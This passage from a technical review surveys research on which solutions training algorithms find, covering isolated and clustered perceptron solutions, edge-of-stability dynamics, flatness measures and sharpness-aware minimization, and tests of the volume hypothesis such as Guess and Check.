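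The same algorithm also gives a path through the cluster. Flipping one of the arbitrary weights and rerunning the voting may change many later weights. To connect the old output to the new one, Abbe and colleagues change the first voted block one weight at a time, rerun the remaining votes after each flip, and bridge the resulting differences in the same way. Each setting on the path has such a small probability of not being a solution that the sum of these probabilities over the whole path goes to zero. Repeating this for each arbitrary weight leads to a solution in which all of them have the opposite sign.

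A further theorem shows that, at higher densities, almost all solutions whose margin is strictly better than required lie in clusters with a diameter proportional to N. This agrees with the physicists' account of dense regions forming around high-margin solutions. The theorem implies that clusters of this size exist at densities up to the capacity in the symmetric model. They also exist up to the capacity in the original model if its capacity varies continuously with the required margin, which Abbe and colleagues had to assume. So if algorithms fail because clusters disappear, the clusters that disappear must be the widest ones.

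### Why a small change in the data defeats a stable algorithm

*Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that algorithms whose output is not too sensitive to the data cannot reliably find isolated solutions outside the wide clusters. An algorithm is *stable* if, with the same random seed, a small change to the inputs alters only a vanishing share of the weights it returns. The change replaces each normally distributed input x with √(1 − η)·x + √η·x′, where x′ is fresh noise. With η = 0.01, the old and new inputs have a correlation of about 0.995. The theorem allows η to shrink toward zero as N grows, though more slowly than log N / N.

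A stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842, at every α and every required margin. The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that a stable algorithm finds one with high probability.

Flipping any one weight of an isolated solution violates some pattern, so at least one sum must lie very close to the boundary. The noise moves that sum much further than its distance from the boundary, and about equally often in either direction, so the solution still satisfies every pattern with probability at most about ½. Every other nearby setting of the weights violated some pattern before the noise, and each becomes a solution with probability at most about ½.

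Because the algorithm is stable, its new output is close to its old one. If the new output is again an isolated solution, the small region around the old output contains exactly one solution to the new problem. This must happen with probability about S, even though each candidate in the region has at most an even chance of being that solution.

Gong and colleagues then split the candidates into two groups, so that the single solution falls in each group with probability at least S/3. Because the candidates are all similar settings, noise that helps one of them satisfy a pattern tends to help the others. A solution in one group therefore doesn't tend to exclude a solution in the other, as it would if the region reliably contained exactly one. By Pitt's correlation inequality, the chance that both groups contain a solution is at least the product of their separate chances, which is at least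 (S/3)(2S/3) = 2S²/9. Whenever both groups contain a solution, the region contains more than one, so 2S²/9 ≤ 1 − S, which gives S ≤ 0.842.

A bound of 0.842 is weak on its own, since it still allows an algorithm that succeeds 80% of the time, which would be very useful. The second theorem is more informative, showing that if a stable algorithm finds some solution with probability approaching 1, its chance of finding an isolated one approaches 0. The reasoning is similar. The noise removes every solution from the region around an isolated solution a fixed share of the time, so an algorithm that often went there would often fail. Combined with the theorem of Gong and Li, this means that every stable algorithm that reliably solves the perceptron with normally distributed inputs returns an atypical solution.

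Kim and Roche's algorithm is provably stable, as is any algorithm that computes its output with polynomials of degree well below N / log N. Gong and colleagues expect that several newer algorithms are also stable but have not proved it. In the symmetric model, they could prove the bound only for much shorter isolation distances, below about √N, and for correspondingly more stable algorithms. Reducing 0.842 to zero is an open problem that they expect to need a new idea, because a region where the number of solutions follows a Poisson distribution can have up to a 37% chance of containing exactly one.

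### Algorithms that cannot revise their choices

Li and Schoenbach obtained the stronger bound in November 2026 for a different class, *online algorithms*, which fix the weights one at a time. When such an algorithm chooses a weight, it can use the inputs that this weight multiplies in every pattern, but not those of later weights, and it cannot change its choice afterwards. Its memory and computing time are unlimited. At every α and every margin, in both models, the probability that it returns an isolated solution goes to zero. This holds even if "isolated" only means that the nearest other solution is slightly more than (log N)⁴ flips away, rather than a fixed fraction of the weights.

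Once fewer weights remain to be set than the isolation distance, at most one way of setting them can give an isolated solution, so each has one correct sign. The remaining inputs are statistically interchangeable, and the algorithm must be able to choose the right sign whichever of them comes next. Li and Schoenbach show that a successful algorithm therefore behaves, with high probability, as if it applied one fixed rule to all the remaining weights.

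Under a fixed rule, the contributions of these weights are independent and their sum is approximately normal. But if only one completion works, flipping any sign must break a pattern, so at least one sum must fall in a very thin band just above its threshold. An approximately normal sum is unlikely to fall in such a band, so the algorithm almost always fails to find that completion.

This result covers Jo and Lee's online algorithm, the source of the α = 0.327 guarantee. It is not clear whether that algorithm is stable, so the April theorem might not apply to it.

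### The overlap gap property

We cannot infer the α at which algorithms stop working from the fact that they avoid isolated solutions. The main tool for that question is the *overlap gap property*. The overlap of two solutions measures how many weights they share. In the simplest version of the property, two solutions can be very similar or very different, but never in between.

This gap can stop a stable algorithm. If we change one training set into an unrelated one in many tiny steps and run the algorithm at each step, its output moves a little each time and ends far from where it started, so at some step it must be at an intermediate distance from the first output. If no solution of the first problem lies at that distance from any solution of the later one, the algorithm must have failed at some step. The gap therefore has to hold between solutions of different but related training sets.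 Gong and colleagues could not prove this for isolated solutions, so they used another argument.

Stronger versions involve more than two solutions. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) counts groups of m solutions in which every pair has the same overlap, and locates the gap using the α at which such groups disappear.

*Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (Li, Schramm and Zhou, 2025) compares such a barrier with what algorithms achieve. Discrepancy minimization is the problem of coloring elements with two colors so that many given sets are all nearly balanced, and the symmetric perceptron is a random version of it. The paper's method, adapted to the original model, first lets each weight take any value between −1 and 1. Among the settings that satisfy every pattern, it picks the one furthest in a random direction, which usually leaves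 many weights at exactly −1 or 1. It then moves the other weights by small random steps. A weight that reaches −1 or 1 stays there, and once a pattern is at its limit, the walk avoids directions that would violate it.

At zero margin, this algorithm provably works up to α = 0.1, compared with 0.005 for Kim and Roche's. For large positive margins, it works at almost every density at which solutions exist. For large negative margins, which allow sums well below zero, solutions exist up to densities of order κ² times the algorithm's limit. The overlap gap property begins at most about (log |κ|)² times above that limit, so stable algorithms, at least, cannot find solutions in most of the range where solutions exist.

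The symmetric model shows a similar pattern when κ is small. *How to escape atypical regions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (Barbier, 2024) reports that Gamarnik and colleagues proved two results: an online algorithm succeeds up to an α of order κ², and the overlap gap property holds from an α of order κ² log(1/κ). For κ = 0.01, these values of α are about 0.0001 and 0.0005, ignoring constant factors, while solutions exist up to α ≈ 0.14.

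Gong and colleagues cite work from 2025 that constructs easy optimization problems with an overlap gap, so the gap does not prove that a problem is hard for every efficient algorithm.

### Do algorithms fail where the wide clusters disappear?

Abbe and colleagues asked in 2021 whether efficient algorithms fail at the same density at which the widest clusters disappear. Gong and Li still listed the question as open in October 2026. Neither density is known for the original model. Baldassi and colleagues conjecture that the algorithms fail at the density where local entropy stops rising steadily with distance, but a region with high local entropy need not be connected by single flips.

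Barbier examined that difference in the symmetric model, using replica calculations and simulations. Planting a solution with any ordinary distribution of sums, including the kind found in the dense regions, still gives an isolated solution. Barbier therefore studied chains in which each solution differs from the previous one by a single flip. At α = 0.5, the simplest chains, in which each solution depends only on its immediate neighbors, can travel arbitrarily far only if κ exceeds about √(0.91 log N). This threshold is about 2.9 for N = 10,000, although solutions exist from κ ≈ 0.32. Chains in which solutions also depend on more distant ones can travel far at smaller κ, so the point at which connected solutions disappear depends on which chains one considers. The calculation does not yet identify the last to disappear.

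*Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) gives the strongest evidence for a link between rare clusters and the success of algorithms. It covers *Lipschitz* algorithms, whose output moves at most L times as far as the data, where L does not grow with N. This class includes many gradient-based methods. For both binary and continuous weights, the paper determines exactly which distributions of the sums W·ξ such algorithms can produce. The proof uses a version of the overlap gap property for whole trees of solutions. These trees branch at every scale, and the distance between two solutions depends only on where their branches split. The paper also constructs an algorithm that reaches the limit. If "rare cluster" means such a tree, the clusters and the success of Lipschitz algorithms are closely tied.

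However, the theorem concerns the best achievable average score over the patterns. A companion paper covers the corresponding thresholds for satisfying every pattern, and Li and Schoenbach note that a numerical value for the original perceptron requires further work. The limit also differs between classes of algorithms. Jo and Lee proved that online algorithms must fail above some density α between 0.327 and 0.367, while message-passing algorithms succeed in simulations at twice that density.

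### Which data, networks and algorithms the theorems cover

All these theorems assume random inputs, and in the original model they also assume random required outputs. If a teacher supplies the outputs, the theorem on isolated solutions does not automatically apply, for the same reason that planting fails there.

These results also concern a single layer, and the isolation results require binary weights. With continuous weights and a required margin of zero or more, the one-layer problem is convex, and efficient algorithms find a solution whenever one exists. Gong and colleagues leave open what happens to suitably defined isolated clusters when the weights are continuous.

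The proofs also cover only particular classes of algorithm, so other algorithms may still succeed. Gong and Li give the example of random XORSAT, a system of random linear equations in 0/1 variables. Several kinds of local algorithm provably fail on it once its solutions form separate clusters, but Gaussian elimination, the standard method for such equations, solves it quickly.

None of the theorems covers SGD on a deep network. SGD changes every weight many times, so it is not an online algorithm. Even if SGD were proved stable, a theorem about the perceptron would still not apply to networks with several layers. Abbe and colleagues suggested investigating whether wide clusters also play a role in learning with more general networks.

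## Why does gradient descent settle in flat regions, and does flatness fix what is learned?

Most networks have real-valued weights, so a solution's neighbors can't be counted. The closest substitute is to measure how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from the solution. The *Hessian* is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. The *sharpness* of a minimum is the largest of these eigenvalues, and a minimum with low sharpness is flat. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima should do better on new data because the weights at a flat minimum can be written down with less precision, which makes the solution simpler in that sense.

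### The stability limit

Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½λx², where x is the displacement from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so a step of size η takes x to (1 − ηλ)x. This brings x closer to the minimum if ηλ is below 2, but if ηλ is above 2, each step overshoots and lands farther away than it started. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness, meaning its largest curvature in any direction, exceeds 2/η.

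*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl that has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. With a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum in the steep direction by −0.8, and gradient descent converges. With a step size of 0.11, the factor is −1.2, so the displacement grows about 9,000-fold in 50 steps, even though the other direction still converges.

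A network with two weights shows what this means for the choice among solutions. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its only training example requires an output of 1 on the input 1. The loss is

L = (ab − 1)²/2

Every point with ab = 1 is a solution, and all these solutions compute the same function, f(x) = x. They form a curved valley. The curvature is zero along the valley and a² + b² across it, so the sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With a step size of 0.1, the sharpness limit for stability is 20, so only the first of these two solutions is stable.

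If gradient descent starts at (5, 0.21), close to a solution with a sharpness of 25, the error swings more widely for a dozen steps and the loss climbs from about 0.001 to more than 8. These swings move the weights along the valley until the weights settle near (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is about 12.8. If it starts at (10, 0.11), where the sharpness is much further above the limit, the weights grow without bound and training fails.

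*Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) analyzes chains of any number of single weights. There too, gradient descent that starts near a sharp minimum can travel along the valley until it reaches a flat enough point. The flattest points are balanced, with all weights equal in size. In the two-weight example, these are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). But gradient descent stops well before those points if it finds a stable solution first. The stability limit rules out the sharpest solutions but doesn't determine which of the others gradient descent reaches.

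### Training at the edge of stability

In real networks, the sharpness often rises until it reaches the limit, 2/η. Cohen and colleagues computed each gradient from the whole training set and found that the sharpness nearly always increased while it was below this limit. They call this *progressive sharpening*. When they trained an image classifier with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

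At ordinary step sizes, the sharpness reached 2/η and the weights began to oscillate, but training did not collapse. The sharpness then stayed at or just above the limit, while the loss fluctuated in the short run but fell over time. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the *edge of stability*. In one run they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, which raised the limit from 200 to 300, and the sharpness immediately began to climb again. Gradient descent evidently tended toward sharper regions rather than flat ones, and the step size limited how sharp they could get.

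In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function on which gradient descent also ends with sharpness just below 2/η. They note that in simpler problems, such as matrix factorization, the final sharpness is often much further below that limit. The two-weight network is one of these simpler problems, and its run ended at a sharpness of 12.8 when the limit was 20.

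Cohen and colleagues did not claim that sharpness affects performance on new data. They also found that with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, sharpness typically drops at the end of training, because the loss curves less once the network assigns high probability to its answers. This exception complicates later comparisons.

### What small batches add

Some minima that are stable under full-batch gradient descent are unstable under SGD with small batches. Suppose the losses on two training examples share a minimum, where their curvatures are 2 and 18. The average curvature is 10, so with a step size of 0.15, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.5, and it converges. SGD with one example per step multiplies the displacement by either 0.7 or −1.7. One step on each example makes the distance from the minimum 1.19 times as large, so SGD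 tends to leave. If both curvatures were 10, SGD would also converge, because every step would multiply the displacement by −0.5.

The general condition in one dimension, for batches of one example, is (1 − ηλ)² + η²s² ≤ 1, where s is the standard deviation of the curvature across examples. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) calls s the *non-uniformity*. It also describes an experiment in which researchers switched from gradient descent to SGD shortly before convergence. The network left the minimum it had been approaching and ended at another with slightly lower test error.

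In models with many weights, noise also tightens the limit on total curvature. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives from a linear approximation of SGD near a minimum that SGD tends to select minima where the Hessian's eigenvalues sum to at most 2/η, however large the model. Full-batch gradient descent limits only the largest eigenvalue, so it could settle at a minimum with a thousand eigenvalues of 1/η each, whose sum is 500 times the bound for SGD.

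Noise can also move the weights along a valley in which every point is stable. Suppose the label in the two-weight example varies randomly around 1 with standard deviation σ. At a point with ab = 1 the average gradient is zero, but the gradient from a single noisy label has an expected squared length of σ²(a² + b²), which is σ² times the sharpness. Earlier theoretical work showed that SGD with small steps behaves approximately as if it were minimizing

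F(w) = L(w) + (η/4) · E‖g(w)‖²

where g is the gradient from one batch and E is the average over batches. Along the valley, F is lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so SGD slowly drifts toward the flattest solutions.

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that low noise and low sharpness coincide only in a special case. They minimized F exactly for deep networks without activation functions and measured sharpness by the sum of the eigenvalues. In these networks, SGD selects the flattest solution only if the label noise is equally strong in every output. In their two-output example with a very deep network, their formula gives a solution about three times as sharp as the flattest when one output has ten times as much noise as the other, and about 25 times as sharp when it has a hundred times as much.

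Ordinary feedforward networks, recurrent networks and transformers also reached sharper solutions as Xu and colleagues made the noise more uneven. Text has uneven noise because a word like "the" is easier to predict than a noun. They suggest that this could lead language models to sharper solutions. Their theory assumes small steps and does not cover the edge of stability.

### Language-model pretraining

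In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 93 million and 170 million weights on web text. Sharpness jumped after the first update and then fell steeply, the opposite of progressive sharpening. This helps explain why developers begin pretraining with very small steps and gradually increase their size. When the researchers shortened this warmup to 16 updates, the loss spiked or stalled.

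Batch size mattered more later in training. After 20,480 steps, the models trained on batches of 0.49 million tokens (word fragments) were in wider basins but had higher loss than those trained on batches of 7.8 million tokens. The large-batch models had processed sixteen times as much text, so noise may not be the only cause of the difference.

A second experiment gives cleaner evidence. After 10 billion tokens, Zhou and colleagues divided the step size by 16, multiplied the batch size by 16, or did both by a factor of four. Each change divides the ratio of step size to batch size by 16, and the three loss curves were nearly identical. Dividing the step size by four without changing the batch size gave a different curve.

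Their theory treats training as a random process that has run long enough to forget where it started. The probability of finding the weights in a basin i is then proportional to

exp(−Lᵢ/τ) / √det Hᵢ

where Lᵢ is the loss at the bottom, Hᵢ is the Hessian there, and τ is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. If two basins have the same loss, the first factor cancels and the wider basin is more likely at any noise level. For instance, if one basin has a quarter of the other's curvature in each of ten directions, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in its favor. More noise also lets a wide basin beat a deeper, narrower one. The formula ranks basins only by loss and shape, so it favors a particular function only if that function's basins are wider or deeper.

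### Seeking flatness on purpose

Some training methods include flatness in the objective. *Entropy-SGD* (2016), whose authors include Baldassi and Zecchina, adapts the local entropy of the binary perceptron to deep networks with continuous weights. It maximizes

G(w) = log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖²) dw′

This integral is large if many weight settings w′ near w have low loss, and γ sets how near they must be. To estimate the gradient of G, the algorithm takes a series of noisy gradient steps around the current weights and averages the settings it visits. It then moves the weights toward that average.

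Foret and colleagues introduced a simpler method, *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM). At each step, it moves the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. In the two-weight network with ρ = 0.05, the highest loss within distance ρ is about 0.0025 around (1, 1) and 0.125 around (10, 0.1). SAM therefore favors (1, 1), although both solutions compute the same function.

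### Wide flat minima in networks with continuous weights

Baldassi, Pittorino and Zecchina (2019), in *Shaping the learning landscape in neural networks around wide flat minima*, looked for a continuous counterpart of the perceptron's dense regions and found a few extremely wide flat minima among many narrower ones, closely resembling the discrete case. Minimizing cross-entropy leads into these wide regions, even though cross-entropy is a different objective from the number of errors. The published version (2020) also gives examples of learning devices that have no wide flat minima.

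With continuous weights, local entropy measures the volume of solutions instead of their number. *Wide flat minima and optimal generalization in classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (2020) subtracts the local entropy of a network without training data, so that the result is zero at distance zero. This difference drops steeply at short distances around a sharp minimum and stays close to zero around a flat one. In the Gaussian mixture problem, local entropy is higher near the best possible classifier, unlike in the binary perceptron, whose teacher is isolated.

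Local entropy can also be used in deep networks, where, as Baldassi and colleagues point out, a margin has no straightforward definition for hidden units. *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) reports that local entropy predicts performance on new data well. This evidence is correlational and weaker than the proofs for the binary perceptron. In the continuous perceptron, algorithms still find solutions after the widest dense regions disappear, so they cannot depend on those regions in the same way.

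### One function, any sharpness

The two-weight example also illustrates an objection to explaining good generalization by flatness. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) applied the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks to whole layers. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α divides the curvature in the first layer's weights by α² and multiplies it by α² in the second layer's. They proved that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an arbitrarily sharp copy that computes the same function. In deeper networks, the same rescaling can raise many Hessian eigenvalues at once.

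In these networks, the whole connected low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume, so measuring that volume does not help compare their flatness. Dinh and colleagues also showed that changing the coordinates of weight space can make a chosen minimum flatter or sharper than the others without changing the function the network computes. They concluded that flatness means little unless one specifies the coordinates.

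A network therefore does not have to be flat to generalize well. But the argument is about which solutions exist, and training may never reach the sharp copies. For example, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 cannot stay at (10, 0.1). Among the networks that training reaches, flatness could still correlate with good generalization, and researchers have often observed that it does.

One reply, used in *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022), is to remove the redundancy before comparing networks. If we require a and b to be equal in size, a two-weight network that computes f(x) = cx has a sharpness of 2|c|, which depends only on the function. Another reply is to use a measure that rescaling cannot change, such as the one in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In the two-weight network, multiplying the curvature in b, which is a², by b² gives (ab)²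 = 1 everywhere in the valley. Petzka and colleagues' *relative flatness* makes a similar correction for a network's last layer, but despite the name, a higher value means a sharper network.

These measures solve the problem of equivalent copies, but the stability limit depends on ordinary sharpness, not on them. The rescaled measure is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), yet gradient descent can stay at only one of them. Evidence that the step size controls ordinary sharpness therefore does not show that it controls relative flatness.

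### Testing the measures that survive rescaling

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) tested relative flatness and another such measure, the Fisher–Rao norm. They trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The training methods included weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and augmentation, which adds rotated and cropped copies of the images. Each method started from the same ten sets of initial weights.

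| Training method | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The flattest networks were the least accurate. However, the networks in the last row fitted only about 98% of the training images, while the baseline networks fitted all of them. The baseline networks were probably also more confident, which lowers curvature under cross-entropy. Augmentation changes the training data, so networks trained with and without it are not solutions to the same problem.

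Comparing the baseline with SAM alone is fairer, because both fitted every training image. SAM raised accuracy by more than seven percentage points but also doubled relative flatness, so its benefit does not seem to come from flatness in this sense. On TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm.

In a simpler experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate two concentric circles of points. As they moved the circles closer together, both measures rose, although every network still classified every test point correctly. Here sharpness reflected how tightly the task required the boundary to fit between the classes.

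### Sharp minima that generalize better

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, compared different solutions to the same small training set. They trained one group of networks on 60 images of handwritten digits and another on all 60,000. Both groups fit the 60 images, but the first reached 67.5% accuracy on new digits and the second 97.7%. They then moved each network's weights in 500 random directions and measured how far the weights could move before the loss on the 60 images exceeded 0.1. The weights of the less accurate networks could move further, so their basins were larger.

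Training on the 60 images reliably found flatter, worse solutions, although better ones existed. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. A convolutional network reached 23.0% accuracy when trained on 0.1% of the data and 75.5% when trained on all of it. The more accurate networks again occupied smaller basins in the small training set's loss landscape.

Sharpness itself was not an advantage. When Fan and colleagues added mislabeled images to the training data, the networks had even smaller basins and generalized badly. With the data held fixed, SAM and smaller batches each produced larger basins and better accuracy. Flatness was therefore useful for comparing optimizers on the same data but misleading for comparing networks trained on different amounts of data. The pattern also weakened on two other tasks, spiral classification and modular arithmetic, where training on larger datasets did not always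 find the largest basin.

Modular arithmetic is also a standard case of *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its examples and much later generalizes. Fan and colleagues found that the basin shrank steadily while test accuracy rose. Han and colleagues (cited by Mason-Williams and colleagues) found that networks had trouble getting past memorization if training could not make them flatter by the relative measure. So whether grokking leads to flatter solutions may depend on how one measures flatness.

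### Where flatness and function are linked

Flatness can constrain the function a network learns because each hidden unit in the first layer computes w·x, so a small change in the weights w can have the same effect on the unit as a small change in the input x. If the network's output barely changes when the first layer's weights change, and those weights are not large, it also barely changes when the input changes. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) connects SGD's stability to this kind of smoothness. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) gives a stronger result for single-input networks trained with large step sizes.

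*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) makes a related argument for classifiers. Random changes to the weights shift the boundary between classes, so a minimum is flat only if the boundary stays well away from the training examples. These arguments concern inputs close to the training data, so flatness may have little effect on what a model does in new situations where competing goals would lead to different behavior.

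The predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is an extreme case. Suppose it learns from one example, in which both inputs and the correct output are 1. Every solution then has sharpness 2, although the solutions give different outputs on the input (1, −1). Flatness therefore cannot explain why gradient descent reached (½, ½). The two-weight valley was the opposite case, because its solutions differed in sharpness but all computed the same function.

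Adding a second layer partly links flatness to what is learned. If we replace w₁ with a₁b₁ and w₂ with a₂b₂, the sharpness at a solution is a₁² + b₁² + a₂² + b₂², which is at least 2(|w₁| + |w₂|). A predictor with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −2 therefore has a sharpness of at least 10, while predictors that use only x₁, only x₂, or half of each can all have a sharpness of 2. Flatness discourages large opposing weights but does not determine which input the network relies on. If x₁ described the coin in the video game and x₂ the right-hand end of the level, flatness would not favor either goal.

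Changing the units breaks this tie. If x₁ is 2 in the training example instead of 1, a solution that uses only x₁ has a sharpness of at least 4, while one that uses only x₂ can still have a sharpness of 2. With a step size of 0.6, the stability limit is about 3.3, so gradient descent could settle on x₂ alone but not on x₁ alone. The limit then affects behavior when the two inputs disagree, but it favors x₂ because of the units, regardless of which input the designer intended.

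A preference for flat weights can therefore help select a goal only if policies with different goals differ in how flat their weights can be, and even then it may select the wrong goal. Fan, Mason-Williams and their colleagues compared classifiers by accuracy, so their experiments don't show whether "go to the coin" or "move right" would have flatter solutions in a trained agent.

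## Does the optimizer choose the solution, or do good solutions fill most of the space?

In the binary perceptron, successful algorithms return solutions that a random draw from all solutions would almost never produce. When a teacher supplies the labels, those solutions also make fewer errors on new inputs than typical ones. Deep networks may be different. According to the *volume hypothesis*, networks that generalize well occupy most of the region of parameter space that fits the training data. A network drawn at random from that region would then do about as well as a trained one, and explaining gradient descent's success would not require assuming that it favors solutions that generalize.

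### Three versions of the hypothesis

The strongest version says that training draws weights from a Bayesian posterior distribution:

p(w) ∝ ρ(w) · exp(−L(w))

Here ρ is a prior density, such as the distribution of initial weights, and L is the loss. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, consider this version probably false for real networks, and a bowl-shaped loss illustrates why. Over time t, gradient descent with tiny steps multiplies the displacement from the minimum in a direction of curvature λ by e^(−λt). Suppose the starting points have variance 1 in every direction, and two directions have curvatures 1 and 2. At t = 5, the weights are spread about 148 times as widely in the flatter direction as in the steeper one, while in the posterior the ratio is only about 1.2.

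Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker version more realistic. In that version, the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume under the prior, but the distribution within the region can be anything.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses "volume hypothesis" for the claim that, among weights with zero training error, those with low error on new data occupy a large volume. This could be true even if volume had no effect on which solution the optimizer found, as in the three-weight network when the search stopped at the first solution. An optimizer that found solutions with probability exactly proportional to their volume would still generalize badly if solutions with high error on new data filled most of the volume.

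### Bad solutions exist but occupy little volume

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* showed that gradient descent avoids bad solutions even when they are nearby. The researchers "poisoned" the loss by adding a term that rewards wrong answers on a second set of examples. Minimizing the combined loss gives a network that fits the training data but fails on new data. In a task with two interleaved spirals of points, they found such networks near every point they checked along the path of ordinary SGD. These networks had less than 53% accuracy on new points, where guessing gives 50%, while SGD reached 98.5%. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network reached 97.1% and a poisoned one 28.2%, though both fit every training image.

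The choice of optimizer did not seem to explain why the networks generalized. Networks trained with thirteen different methods, two of which did not follow the gradient, all generalized well on CIFAR-10. The architecture mattered much more. When both were trained with SGD, a ResNet with about 270,000 weights reached 92% accuracy, and a linear model with about 298,000 weights reached 49%.

The researchers compared the basins' volumes by measuring them as Fan and colleagues later did, but in 3,000 random directions. If r is the distance to the edge of the basin in one direction and n is the number of weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, so small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. With 270,000 weights, a basin 10% wider in every direction has more than 10¹¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume. On the house numbers, the good basins were at least 10,000 orders of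 magnitude larger than the bad ones.

That comparison is between individual basins, but the hypothesis is about total volume. As Fan and colleagues point out, many small basins can together hold more volume than a few large ones. A poisoned network also has to satisfy extra constraints, which would shrink its basin even if they were sensible. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, adding correctly labeled data also shrank the basins, so a small basin is not in itself a sign of bad generalization.

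*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* also tested a case where a good solution has a small volume. The task was to separate rings of red and blue points. When the gap between the inner rings was wide, networks reliably learned a circular boundary. When the gap was narrow, a circle could still separate the rings and was the simplest rule from a human point of view, but it would have passed very close to many points. SGD instead found irregular boundaries that picked out the red points individually.

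### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested the hypothesis on functions instead of basins. For each function f that fits a training set S, it compared P_SGD(f|S), the chance that SGD ends at a network computing f, with P_B(f|S), the chance that a random network computes f given that the network fits S.

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 other images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They estimated P_SGD from a million training runs. Drawing random networks until some fit all 10,000 images was infeasible, so they approximated P_B with a Gaussian process, a formula for random networks that becomes exact as the layers become infinitely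 wide.

The two distributions agreed closely. In both, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability. The average error was slightly lower for the Bayesian sample (1.61%) than for SGD (1.88%). Probabilities also correlated well for convolutional networks on images of clothing, for a recurrent network on movie reviews, and for several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the inductive bias is present before training starts, and that the optimizer and its settings have smaller effects.

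The strength of this evidence depends on the Gaussian process approximation. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. The agreement may also be less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so a function's probability follows approximately from how often each image is misclassified. Two procedures that misclassify the same few digits at similar rates will then also produce each function with similar probability. All 100 test images were ordinary digits, so the experiment does not show whether the procedures would agree on unusual inputs.

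### Guess and Check

*Guess and Check* tests the hypothesis without that approximation. It draws random weights until a draw fits the training data, as in the redrawing procedure for the three-weight network. The number of draws required limits the method to tiny datasets. If each draw labeled two-class examples by coin flip, fitting 16 examples would take about 65,000 draws on average, and fitting 32 would take about four billion.

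*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) reported that two optimizers that use no gradients, Pattern Search and Guess and Check, reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples. Chiang et al. took this as evidence that generalization does not depend on any special bias of SGD.

Peleg and Hein traced the similarity to SGD's initial weights. Chiang et al. drew each one uniformly between −1 and 1, which is large for these networks. Large weights produce large outputs, so once a network classifies every training example correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny and it almost stops changing. The scale of the weights doesn't affect Guess and Check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number does not change a ReLU network's classifications.

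Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With large initial weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With standard initial weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while Guess and Check's stayed about the same. When SGD started from networks that Guess and Check had found, it improved almost all of them, even though they already fit the training data perfectly. Good networks evidently occupied a small share of the volume of solutions that fit the training data.

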